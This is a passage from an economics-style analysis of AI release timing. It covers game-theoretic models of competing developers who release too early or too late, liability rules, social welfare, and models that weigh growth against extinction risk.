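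## A model with all three forces: when releases come too early and when too late

The accident model leaves out competition for customers, and the race models leave out what developers learn from a rival's release. Choi and colleagues put both competition and learning into one game, in which developers can release too early or too late. In their game, a developer loses nothing when a rival fails, but an extension near the end of this section adds that loss.

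### How the game works

Two developers each choose whether to release in the first period or wait. A developer alone in the market earns 1 in each period if its system is safe and pays the liability L if it is unsafe. If both release together, they split the market, so each earns or pays half as much. Second-period profit counts δ times as much as first-period profit.

At the end of the first period, a developer that waited has its own private test result and can see how any release by its rival turned out. It releases in the second period if it then expects a profit. If its rival already has a safe product on the market, the developer that waited gets only 1 − k of the customers.

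Choi and colleagues concentrate on releases that lose money on average in their first period, which happens when p is above 1/(1 + L). Below that threshold, an early release brings in both profit and information, so developers release at once whether they compete or cooperate. The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1, which would be an alarming risk for a real product, but it falls as liability rises and is 0.1 when L = 9.

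As in the accident model, a developer may release even if it expects a loss at first, because it can keep selling a safe system and withdraw an unsafe one. If L = δ = 1, a lone developer that couldn't test would release whenever p was below 0.67. With a test that catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems, it would release early only if p was below 0.53, and would otherwise test first.

With two developers, each one's incentive to release depends on what its rival does. If the rival releases, the developer's incentive to match is the profit from releasing too minus the profit from waiting and watching. If the rival waits, the developer's incentive to go first is the profit from releasing alone minus the profit from waiting too.

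| Incentive to match | Incentive to go first | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Both release |
| Positive | Negative | Both release, or both wait |
| Negative | Positive | One releases and the other waits |
| Negative | Negative | Both wait |

### When tests catch every unsafe system

If the test is perfect (β = 1), developers learn nothing from a release that they wouldn't learn from testing. An early release then changes their combined profit only by adding the expected profit of the first period,

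$$E=(1-p)-pL$$

which is negative in the cases considered here. The developers would therefore earn most together if both waited.

A developer may release anyway to win customers it can keep. This advantage matters only if both systems are safe. If only one is safe, its developer has the whole second-period market regardless of who went first. The expected gain from going first is therefore

$$G=\delta\left(k-\tfrac12\right)\left[(1-p)^2+\rho p(1-p)\right]$$

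where the square brackets contain the probability that both systems are safe. The incentive to go first is E + G. The incentive to match is E/2 + G, because two developers that release together also split the expected first-period loss.

Suppose p = 0.56 and L = δ = 1, so E is −0.12. Both developers wait if G is below 0.06, and both release if it is above 0.12. Between those values, each developer does what it expects the other to do.

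| Correlation of risks (ρ) | Outcome if the first mover keeps 70% (k = 0.7) | Outcome if it keeps 90% (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both wait (G = 0.04) | Either (G = 0.08) |
| 0.5 | Either (G = 0.06) | Both release (G = 0.13) |
| 1 | Either (G = 0.09) | Both release (G = 0.18) |

A higher correlation encourages a race because it raises the chance that two safe systems will compete in the second period. Industry-wide similarity can therefore make developers more reckless even when they have nothing to learn from each other.

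In the cases marked "either" in the table, both developers would earn more if both waited. They may still release because each fears being left behind, even though neither wants to go first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by FOMO (fear of missing out).

Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to answer an opponent's Unsafe move with one of their own, which looks like this kind of fear. But participants could also gain by getting ahead of a cautious opponent, so we can't separate the two motives using this game.

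### When the two systems share every flaw

If ρ = 1, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, so one release settles the question for both developers. This gives each a strong reason to let the other go first. The payoffs are

| This developer | Rival | This developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Releases | ½[(1 + δ)(1 − p) − pL] |
| Releases | Waits | (1 + δk)(1 − p) − pL |
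| Waits | Releases | δ(1 − k)(1 − p) |
| Waits | Waits | ½δ[(1 − p) − (1 − β²)pL] |

A developer that waits while its rival releases can't lose money, because it enters only if the rival's system was safe. If both wait, each relies on its own test. An unsafe pair then stays off the market only if both tests catch the problem, which happens with probability β².

If L = δ = 1, three limits on the odds that the systems are unsafe determine the outcome. A developer matches its rival's release if

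$$\frac{p}{1-p}<2k$$

It goes first if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{2k+1}{1+\beta^2}$$

And an early release raises the developers' combined profit if

$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{1}{\beta^2}$$

The developers' combined profit is the same whether one or both release early, because a second release adds no information and only divides the same market and liability between them.

All three limits are equal when β² = 1/(2k). With k = 0.7, this happens when the test catches about 85 per cent of unsafe systems. With a better test, developers can err only by being too reckless, and with a worse one, only by being too cautious. The next table shows both cases, stopping where even a clean test would no longer justify a release in the second period.

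| Test precision (β) | Probability of being unsafe (p) | What the developers do | What would maximise their combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 to 0.55 | Both release | Early release |
| 0.9 | 0.55 to 0.57 | Both release | Both wait |
| 0.9 | 0.57 to 0.58 | Both release or both wait | Both wait |
| 0.9 | 0.58 to 0.84 | Both wait | Both wait |
| 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.58 | Both release | Early release |
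| 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.61 | One releases | Early release |
| 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.64 | Both wait | Early release |
| 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.70 | Both wait | Both wait |

The ranges in which developers make a mistake are narrow, each about three percentage points wide. Higher liability moves these ranges to lower risks. If L were 9, the race with β = 0.9 would occur when p was between about 0.12 and 0.13.

When only one developer releases, the one that waits earns more. At p = 0.60 and β = 0.75, the developer that releases earns 0.08 and the one that waits earns 0.12. Each would prefer the other to go first, and the model does not determine which one will. If each chose at random, with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between releasing and waiting, each would release 36 per cent of the time. Neither would release 41 per cent of the time, even though one release would raise their combined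 profit from 0.14 to 0.20. Choi and colleagues count this range as free of mistakes because they consider only equilibria without random choices.

### A race and a standoff

Two examples, a race and a standoff, show how the two mistakes arise. In both, the systems share every flaw, the two periods count equally, liability equals the profit from a safe system, and the first mover keeps 70 per cent of the market (ρ = δ = L = 1, k = 0.7). In the race, p is 0.56 and the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems, while in the standoff, p is 0.62 and the test catches 75 per cent.

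| This developer | Rival | Its profit in the race example | Its profit in the standoff example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Releases | 0.160 | 0.070 |
| Releases | Waits | 0.188 | 0.026 |
| Waits | Releases | 0.132 | 0.114 |
| Waits | Waits | 0.167 | 0.054 |

In the race example, each developer earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. Releasing earns it 0.160 instead of 0.132 if the rival releases, and 0.188 instead of 0.167 if the rival waits. Both therefore release and earn 0.160 each, although each would have earned 0.167 if both had waited.

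In the standoff example, each developer does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, a developer earns 0.114 by waiting and 0.070 by releasing too. If the rival waits, a developer earns 0.054 by also waiting but only 0.026 by releasing first, because the first mover takes the whole first-period risk and then gives up 30 per cent of the market if the system proves safe. Both therefore wait and earn 0.054 each, although they would have earned 0.070 each by releasing together.

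The race costs the developers about 4 per cent of their profit and the standoff about 22 per cent, not counting any harm to users and bystanders.

The joint-profit benchmark also leaves out the benefit of sharing test results. Choi and colleagues let the developers coordinate their first-period releases, but each still keeps its test result to itself. If one company owned both systems, it would compare the results, and a single failed test would keep both systems off the market. In the standoff example, waiting would then earn a combined profit of 0.34, far more than the 0.14 from an early release. Judged against this single owner, the developers are right to wait, and their mistake is keeping their test results secret.

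With β = 0.75, an owner that pooled the test results would wait whenever p was above 0.52. Two rivals would both release whenever p was below 0.58, so they would be too reckless at any p between 0.52 and 0.58. The finding that competition can make developers too cautious therefore depends heavily on whether cooperation includes sharing test results.

### What changes as the risk rises

Most real systems share some flaws but not all, and most tests are imperfect. For this general case, Choi and colleagues set L = δ = 1 and ask which mistakes can occur at each level of risk. If there are two equilibria, they assume at first that the developers reach the one that is better for both.

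As p rises from 0.5, developers can at first be too reckless, then too cautious, and finally neither. With k = 0.7, a race to the bottom is possible until p reaches 0.58, and too little entry is possible between 0.58 and 0.73. Above 0.73, both developers wait, which also maximises their combined profit.

At lower risks, there is a good chance that two safe systems will compete in the second period, so developers care a lot about winning customers early. As p rises, this competition matters less, and the chance to avoid a costly failure by watching a rival matters more. Eventually, the expected cost of an early release exceeds the combined value of what both developers could learn from it.

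This sequence describes which mistakes are possible for some combination of β and ρ. An industry with a given test would not necessarily pass through both mistakes as its systems became riskier. When ρ = 1, for example, the quality of the test determines whether a rising p can lead to a race or to too little entry, so the same industry can't go from one to the other.

The results also depend on the assumption that developers reach the better equilibrium. If fear can lead them to the worse one, races become possible under many more conditions, including when the systems' risks are independent. In the race example with ρ = 0, each developer would earn 0.289 if both waited and 0.283 if both released, and either outcome could occur.

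Expectations can also make developers too cautious. In the standoff example with ρ = 0, each developer would earn 0.188 if both released and 0.165 if both waited. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the developers might wait only because each expects the other to.

### The first-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage only moves customers from one developer to the other, so it changes what the developers do but not what would maximise their combined profit. It makes each developer keener to release, which causes them to release too early in the race example but stops them from waiting too long in the standoff example.

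| Share kept by the first mover (k) | Race example, where waiting is best | Standoff example, where early release is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Both wait | Both wait |
| 0.64 | Both release or both wait | Both wait |
| 0.70 | Both release | Both wait |
| 0.80 | Both release | One releases |
| 0.85 | Both release | Both release |

In the standoff example, a developer goes first once k exceeds about 0.77, because it can then keep enough of the market to make up for the risk. In the general case, when p is below two-thirds, a larger k changes the possible mistake from being too cautious to being too reckless. Above two-thirds, k doesn't affect which mistake is possible.

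Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, also find that a lasting advantage can help. They study firms deciding whether to enter a market that may turn out to be unprofitable. If customers are slow to switch, the first firm keeps more of the benefit of entering first, so it has less reason to wait for its rival to enter. A policy that weakened first-mover advantages in AI could therefore prevent a race in one market but prolong a standoff in another.

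### The correlation of risks

A higher correlation can worsen both mistakes. In the race example, the developers might release or wait if ρ is below 0.62, but above that they always release, although waiting would be better. In the standoff example, they might do either if ρ is below 0.79, but above that they always wait, although releasing would be better.

Correlation has these opposite effects because it changes two incentives. It makes a contest between two safe products more likely, which strengthens the incentive to go first. It also makes a rival's result more informative, which can weaken the incentive to match.

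The second effect appears only if the rival's failure would change a developer's decision. In the standoff example, if ρ was below 0.47, a developer with a clean test would release even after its rival's failure, so it would have no reason to wait for the rival's result. Choi and colleagues show that in such cases a rival's release always makes a developer more willing to release, which is why races driven by fear of missing out are so common in their model.

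Developers can also have a reason to wait when ρ = 0, meaning a rival's release tells them nothing about their own system. Suppose p is 0.62, the test catches 78 per cent of unsafe systems, and there is no first-mover advantage. If the rival releases, a developer earns 0.188 by releasing too but 0.197 by waiting, because the rival has a 62 per cent chance of failing and leaving it the whole market. Both therefore wait and earn 0.181. Choi and colleagues describe this as free-riding on a rival's exit. Similar delays by real companies wouldn't necessarily mean they were waiting for safety evidence.

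### The precision of tests

Better tests make waiting more attractive, but they don't steadily reduce the risk of releasing too early or too late. In the race example, developers release early when β is below 0.89, and rightly, because their tests would miss too much. Between 0.89 and 0.94, they still release early, although waiting would be better. Above 0.94, they might wait, but fear of missing out could still lead to a race, even with a perfect test.

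In the standoff example, one developer releases when β is between 0.62 and 0.69, and one release is enough to maximise combined profit. If the test improves so that β is between 0.69 and 0.78, neither releases, although combined profit would be higher if one did. If the test improves further, both are right to wait.

Developers can make the wrong decision at these intermediate levels because the test quality at which an individual developer changes its decision differs from the quality at which the jointly best decision changes. In the standoff example, improving the test from 0.65 to 0.75 would lead the only willing developer to stop releasing before the test was good enough to replace the evidence from its release.

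### Adding a catastrophe that hits both developers

The following extension adds the shared catastrophic cost, h, and is not one of Choi and colleagues' results. Suppose each developer loses h if either releases an unsafe system in either period. Each loses h only once, in addition to any liability.

When ρ = 1, an early release by either developer leads to the shared loss with probability p. If both wait, the loss occurs only if the systems are unsafe and at least one test misses the problem, which has probability p(1 − β²).

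The incentive to match stays the same because h cancels out, as it did in Tan's suicide region. But the incentive to go first falls by pβ²h, because a developer whose rival is waiting can prevent the loss by also waiting, if both tests catch the flaw.

In the race example, the incentive to go first becomes negative when the shared loss h exceeds about 0.047, which is less than 5 per cent of what a lone seller of a safe system earns in one period. Mutual waiting then becomes an equilibrium, but the race remains one too, however large h is.

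If h = 1 in the race example, each developer expects to lose 0.40 if both release and to gain 0.06 if both wait. A developer that waits while its rival releases expects to lose 0.43. So if each is convinced that the other will release, both release, even though both would do better if they both waited.

Waiting can reduce the danger if the systems don't share every flaw. With ρ = 0.8, a developer that releases alongside its rival adds some risk of its own, so the shared loss also weakens the incentive to match. The race stops being an equilibrium when h exceeds about 1.6.

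In the standoff example, by contrast, the developers already wait, and the shared loss gives them more reason to. It also makes an early release less attractive for the pair. Once h exceeds about 0.045, waiting maximises their combined profit, so the developers are no longer too cautious.

The case for more early releases is therefore strongest when a failure would mainly hurt the developer responsible. If it would also damage the rival, both developers may do better to wait. In these examples, even slight damage to the rival can be enough to make waiting better.

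### More than two developers

The model has two developers, and it isn't clear whether adding more would make releasing too early or releasing too late more common. Additional developers strengthened free-riding in the accident model, but they can also strengthen the pressure to release first.

In a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) finds only the second effect. In the model, systems become better and safer with time, the first developer to release keeps a larger share of the market, and developers learn nothing from each other's releases. Developers always release too early, and more competition makes this worse.

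The pressure to release early can be severe. In one version of Qi's example, quality gets 63 per cent of the way to its maximum in the first year, and developers discount future profit at 10 per cent a year. A developer without rivals would release after 2.4 years, but with one rival and a first mover that keeps 70 per cent of the market, the first release comes after less than five months. Qi's model can't be used to tell whether free-riding would offset this pressure, because it leaves out the causes of free-riding.

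### More than two periods

In the race example, each developer loses only 0.007, partly because the model has only two periods and neither developer can release before the first. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) study a winner-take-all race in which evidence about one risky project applies to all the firms. When the firms are evenly matched, competition eliminates their profit. Choi and colleagues regard that race as an extreme case of their model, with ρ and k both equal to 1.

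The game by Chen and colleagues runs in continuous time, and the same market can go through a period when firms enter too early and a period when they wait too long. Each firm privately investigates the market and can see when its rival enters, but not how well the rival does. A firm that enters early has had little time to investigate, so its entry reveals little and its rival won't follow immediately. The first firm to enter therefore has the market to itself for a while, which makes entering first attractive.

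A later entry shows that the firm has investigated for a long time without finding bad news. The rival then follows at once, so going first is no longer an advantage. Between the early and late phases, neither firm enters. Entry in the early phase comes too soon to maximize the firms' combined profit, but if neither firm enters then, the first entry tends to come too late.

A long gap between the first and second releases may therefore mean that the first came too early, while a quick response may mean that both came too late. This may seem surprising, because AI releases in quick succession look like a race. However, Chen and colleagues model uncertainty about profits, and the firms in their model learn from a rival's confidence, not its safety record.

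### Partial evidence and lasting harm

In Choi and colleagues' game, a release reveals the truth no matter how few people use the system. In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the chance of discovering a harm rises with the scale of use. Gans considers a planner who wants the best outcome for society and does not model competing developers.

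Suppose using a system brings a benefit of 1, an unsafe system also causes damage of 2, and the two periods count equally. Under Gans's payoffs, if the planner can withdraw the system after discovering harm, full release is worthwhile up to p = 0.67, the same limit as for the lone developer that can't test. If the planner can't withdraw it, full release is best only up to p = 0.33. Above that, the planner should release the system to only some users, or not at all.

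In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), society learns about a technology's risks over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. Gans points out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume evidence arrives even if nobody uses the technology, an assumption that makes delay more attractive.

In Choi and colleagues' game, each developer releases to the whole market or not at all. If a small release could provide most of the evidence, a developer in the standoff example would risk less by going first. But it might win fewer lasting customers, so the effect on its decision is uncertain.

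Lasting harm would change both examples. If a failed system caused the same liability again in the second period, two developers that released together would each expect to lose 0.12 in the race example and 0.24 in the standoff example. Each would wait regardless of what its rival did, and waiting would maximise their combined profit. But if other people bore the continuing harm, the developers' original incentives would remain.

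### Prices and safety work

In the basic model, two competing developers together earn as much as one would alone. Choi and colleagues also examine a case in which competition slightly reduces the profit from each customer. In that case, the ordinary race to the bottom occurs under a wider range of conditions, while the effect on too little entry is mixed.

A larger omission is that developers in the model can't make their systems safer. If a test reveals that a system is unsafe, the developer can't repair it and can only abandon it. Developers also can't reduce p by spending more on safety before release, a possibility that Choi and colleagues name as an important subject for future work.

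Safety work could affect the timing in either direction. A developer that could use the extra time to fix flaws would gain more by waiting. But a developer that expected a race might spend less on safety beforehand, as firms do in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. The race would then raise p as well as bring the release forward, so a model that keeps p fixed would underestimate the damage.

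## Whether competition makes deployment too cautious once lost benefits are counted

The developers lost about 4 per cent of their profit in the race example and about 22 per cent in the standoff example. Those figures exclude users, who lose out when a useful product is delayed, and bystanders, who lose out when a dangerous one is released. Either group may have more at stake than the developers, so counting their losses can turn an apparent mistake into the right decision, or the reverse.

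### The case that developers are too slow

Suppose a safe system earns its developer 1 and gives users a benefit of C = 2 beyond what they pay. The developer receives a third of the value it creates, so when it delays deployment, it loses only a third of what society loses.

C is hard to measure because sales don't show how much more users would have paid. Gans points to several studies in which AI raised productivity, especially among less skilled and less experienced workers. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2023 forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth until 2040. At those rates, starting a year late would leave output roughly 0.6 to 3.6 per cent lower in each later year. That is a large loss, but the forecast covers far more than one system's release and doesn't divide the gain between users and developers.

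Competition lowers prices, which passes more of the gain to users. Choi and colleagues show that when rivalry slightly reduces the profit from each customer, a developer has less reason to release early, whatever its rival does. In the race example, both developers still release early if profit per customer falls by less than about 9 per cent. Only one does if it falls by between 9 and 24 per cent, and both wait if it falls by more than 24 per cent. Users would gain most from early release in that last case, when neither developer offers it.

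Developers are also more likely to be blamed for harm than for delay. Choi and colleagues note that their model fits driverless cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and driverless cars would kill 500. Each year of delay would then lead to 500 more deaths. But once the cars were deployed, the developer would have to answer to 500 bereaved families a year, while the 500 people saved wouldn't know they had been saved. The developer could lose money on a technology that halved deaths if courts made it pay for every death and nobody paid it for the lives saved.

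Delaying release can lead to more deaths even if the cars might be dangerous. Suppose a 30 per cent chance that a hidden flaw would make them kill 1,500 people a year instead of 500. If the developer releases at once and withdraws flawed cars after a year, it saves an average of 550 lives over two years. If it first spends a year on a test that catches half of all flaws, it saves an average of 275 over the same period.

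There is some evidence that liability discourages innovation. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. The size of the fall suggests that companies respond strongly to the prospect of blame, though the finding covers patents rather than releases, and some of the lost inventions may have been dangerous.

Free-riding then adds to the delay. In the standoff example, each developer prefers to let the other take the first risk, and the users who would benefit can't easily get together to pay one of them to go first.

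### Harm that developers do not pay for

But developers also avoid paying for much of the harm. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and it may pay nothing for damage that nobody can trace to its product. If a failure costs society D = 10 and its developer L = 1, the developer ignores nine-tenths of the harm but, with C = 2, only two-thirds of the benefit.

Choi and colleagues work out when the two omissions cancel. For a single developer, private and social incentives agree when

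$$L=\frac{D}{1+C}$$

A safe system is worth 1 + C times as much to society as to the developer. If society's loss from a failure is also 1 + C times the developer's, every option's value to society is 1 + C times the developer's profit from it, so society and the developer rank the options in the same order. If L is higher, the developer is too cautious, and if L is lower, it is too reckless.

When C = 2, the developer should therefore pay for only a third of the harm it causes. It receives only a third of the benefit, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would keep worthwhile products off the market. Victims need not bear the rest, because the rule sets only what the developer pays, and a government could still compensate them in full.

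With two developers, the same rule aligns their combined profit with social welfare, but it doesn't stop them from racing or waiting for each other. If C = 2 and D = 10, the rule sets L at 3.33. With the other figures from the race example, both developers then release early when p is between 0.27 and 0.28, although they and society would do better if they waited. With the figures from the standoff example, both wait when p is between 0.32 and 0.35, although an early release would be better.

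### The race and the standoff with everyone counted

In both examples, the two systems share every flaw (ρ = 1) and the two periods count equally (δ = 1). An early release brings two periods of benefit if the systems are safe, and one period of harm if they are not:

$$W_{\text{early}}=2(1-p)(1+C)-pD$$

If both developers wait, the benefit comes only in the second period. Harm occurs if the systems are unsafe and at least one developer's test misses the problem:

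$$W_{\text{wait}}=(1-p)(1+C)-p(1-\beta^2)D$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that early release is better for society if

$$(1-p)(1+C)>\beta^2pD$$

The left-hand side is the expected benefit lost by waiting, and the right-hand side is the expected harm that testing would prevent. The developers' joint-profit condition has the same form, with 1 in place of 1 + C and L in place of D.

The next table applies these formulas to the race example (p = 0.56, β = 0.9) and the standoff example (p = 0.62, β = 0.75), with C = 2.

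| Value to society | Race example, D = 2 | Race example, D = 10 | Standoff example, D = 2 | Standoff example, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 1.52 | −2.96 | 1.04 | −3.92 |
| Both wait and test | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.60 | −1.57 |

When D is 2, early release is better in both examples. The race is good for society even though it hurts the developers, and the standoff deprives users of a worthwhile product. When D is 10, waiting is better in both examples. The race is then a serious mistake, and the standoff prevents an early release that would be an even worse one.

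Early release is right only if D is below about 2.9 in the race example and 3.3 in the standoff. Larger benefits to users would raise those thresholds. With D at 10, early release would be right only if users gained more than 9.3 times the developers' profit in the race example, or 8.2 times in the standoff.

In the last column, even waiting leaves society worse off than if nobody ever released. The developers that look cautious in the first period are too reckless in the second, because each relies on its own test and there is a 44 per cent chance that at least one test misses an unsafe pair. If they compared results and a single failed test stopped both, waiting would be worth 0.75 instead of −1.57. The 0.75 figure depends on the tests missing flaws independently, so developers that used similar tests would gain less.

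Choi and colleagues show that if the periods count equally and D is large enough, waiting is better for society than early release. Their comparison for two developers leaves out the option of never releasing, although they include it for a single developer. Never releasing is best once D exceeds about 4.2 in the standoff example and about 12.4 in the race example, where the tests are better.

### How much of the caution comes from competition

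Both examples involve systems that are more likely than not to be unsafe. Suppose instead that p is 0.05, with C = 2, a test that catches 75 per cent of unsafe systems and a first mover that keeps 70 per cent of the market. Early release is then better for society than waiting as long as D is below about 101. Releasing a fairly safe product early can therefore be justified even if a failure would do a hundred times as much harm as a safe system earns in a period.

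Whether developers do release depends mostly on how much of the harm they pay for.

| What a developer pays for a failure | Harm (D) at which both wait although early release is better | Harm (D) at which both release although waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| The whole harm | 29 to 101 | None |
| A third of the harm, as the rule requires | 88 to 101 | None |
| A fixed amount of 1 | None | Above 101 |

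In the second row, the range is narrow and rivalry is the only reason for the mistake, because two developers maximising their combined profit would release whenever that was best for society. In the first row, most of the excess caution would remain if the developers cooperated, since they would still pay for all the harm and receive only a third of the benefit. In the third row, the developers are never too cautious.

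Competition can therefore make developers too cautious even after the law has dealt with uncompensated harm and benefit, but liability matters much more in this example. A delay blamed on free-riding might actually be due to a company's fear of lawsuits.

### Whether society has to release a system to learn about it

The examples so far assume that testing provides some evidence without a release. Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

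Gans's main model leaves out "lab learning", his term for learning that needs no release. If p, the probability that the system is unsafe, is 0.6 in the earlier example with his payoffs, a benefit of 1 and damage of 2, releasing the system to everyone loses 0.2 on average in the first period. Society withdraws the system if it proves unsafe, so the second period is worth 0.4 on average and the release is worth 0.2 overall. If nobody uses the system in the first period, society learns nothing, and p is still too high to justify a release in the second.

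Good enough laboratory testing would make waiting the better choice. If tests during the first period could establish whether the system is safe, waiting would be worth 0.4, twice as much as releasing at once. The two options are equally good if the tests detect two-thirds of unsafe systems. Part of the dispute is therefore about β, the precision of the tests, which Gans's main model in effect sets at zero.

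Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that evidence comes with time. In their model, society can replace an old technology with a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant rate, however many sectors have switched. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before a technology is in full use.

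Both assumptions can be right, depending on who is deciding. A single developer gets evidence from its rival's release without doing anything, much as society does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The industry as a whole gets evidence only if some developer releases first, as in Gans's model. If each developer expects evidence to come with time, they can all be waiting for evidence that none of them is producing.

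### What else divides Gans from Acemoglu and Lensman

The two models also differ on whether society can undo a release. In Gans's model, learning from use always favours faster adoption if withdrawal is possible. If withdrawal is impossible, and the benefit and damage are the same as before, the best first step is to serve about three-quarters of users when p is 0.4 and half when p is 0.5. A planner who would have released to everyone becomes more careful, but one who would have released to nobody may try a small release to learn from it.

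Acemoglu and Lensman assume that some sectors can't switch back after a disaster. One of their examples is the use of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to reverse even if it harmed students' learning. Gans also discusses education but worries that schools might reject something useful. A short trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and demotivates students, without showing the longer-term gains from personalised teaching. Both concerns are reasonable, and a trial in a few schools would partly address both.

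The third difference is that the damage in Acemoglu and Lensman's model grows with the technology's abilities. In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of ever occurring and, if it does, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one, which improves by 2 per cent a year. Damage in each sector ranges from one to five times the value of its output.

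| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors adopt after | All sectors have adopted after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | About 18 years | About 43 years |
| 3.8% | About 9 years | About 59 years |

The first dates follow from the paper's formula, and the second match the roughly 40 and 60 years it reports. A faster-improving technology attracts its first users sooner but takes longer to reach the most dangerous sectors, because a more capable system does more damage if it goes wrong. Waiting also sacrifices less than one might expect, because most of the benefits lie in the distant future and a short delay hardly affects them.

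The result reverses if damage stays constant. Acemoglu and Lensman show in their *Online Appendix* (2024) that faster improvement then always makes faster adoption optimal, and that society adopts much sooner overall. They think growing damage better describes many of the feared dangers of AI. This seems right for cyberattacks or disinformation, where a more capable system can do more harm, but less so for everyday errors, which may become rarer as systems improve.

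The 40 to 60 years also depend on the starting point. Both technologies are equally productive at first, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new technology were already much better, an earlier start would be justified.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt too early, but their assumptions rule out adopting too late. Each firm keeps the whole benefit of what it produces and bears at most the full damage, so the model leaves out benefits that users don't pay for. Firms also have no reason to wait for one another's experience, since evidence arrives whether or not anyone adopts. The model therefore helps explain what careful adoption might look like, but it can't show whether competition makes developers too cautious.

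### Accepting some risk of extinction for growth

If C is large enough, the formula for early release would justify almost any risk. But C measures benefits in money, and people who are already rich gain less from extra money. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) examines this effect when the possible harm is human extinction.

Suppose society can use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

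$$\text{annual risk}\times v<\text{annual growth}$$

where v is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, from a value of about $250,000 for a year of life and annual consumption of about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their lives. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

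The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In one common model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. In another common model, well-being has an upper limit. Under a standard version of that model, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

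If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society shouldn't use the AI at all in either model, because 2 per cent times 6 is more than 10 per cent. Jones chose these risks only as illustrations. But no expert could reliably measure the difference between 1 and 2 per cent, and it changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, so the case for a gamble can't rest much on large benefits alone.

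Even if people agreed on the risk, they would also disagree about whether to take the gamble. Jones expects poorer people to accept more danger than the rich because they gain more from growth. The owners and managers of AI companies are mostly well off, but they would receive an unusually large share of the profits, so it isn't obvious whether they would be more or less careful than the public.

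Jones finds an important exception. Large risks could be worth taking if AI also extended people's lives, because that benefit would be of the same kind as the harm and would not lose its value as people became richer.

### When delay itself costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds on that exception. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that such a system might cure.

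In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch ends ageing and gives them about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An unsuccessful launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy as long as

$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

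The 97 per cent is a break-even point for average life expectancy, and few people would accept a gamble close to it. It also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that a pause is often worthwhile while safety research is making quick progress. He expects the quickest progress just after the system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

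If we leave out discounting and improvements in the quality of life from Bostrom's trade-off, a longer pause is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger percentage than the percentage of people who die during it. His models assume that one person in 40 dies each year. If the risk of failure is 20 per cent, a year's pause must therefore reduce that risk by about 2 percentage points, which is one-fortieth of the 80 per cent chance of success.

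That assumption makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A death rate of one in 40 matches an average of 40 remaining years only if people are equally likely to die at every age. Most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about one in 130 people worldwide each year. At that rate, a year's pause would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports longer pauses than his figures suggest, at least for pauses short enough that the population doesn't age much.

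Competition would help with the first half of Bostrom's plan by getting developers to a powerful system sooner, but it would hinder the second half, the pause. A developer that paused for a year might lose its lead, so the pressure to keep going would be greatest in the months when, by Bostrom's account, safety work achieves most. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

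Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fairly describes its advice for the years before a powerful system exists, but not for the period just afterwards. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's model and also considers pauses. An August 2025 correction to that work showed that a pause was optimal in some cases where a coding error had hidden this result.

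The larger limitation is that Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He writes in the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising the risk of extinction, but set it aside. For existing people, a long delay can be as deadly as a failed launch. For future generations, a delay of a few decades matters little compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing. Someone who cares about both groups would accept much less risk than his models allow.

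Developers might also accept more risk than humanity should. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a larger one. Safer methods wouldn't always reduce the total risk, because they might encourage such actors to launch sooner.

### Where extinction breaks the calculation

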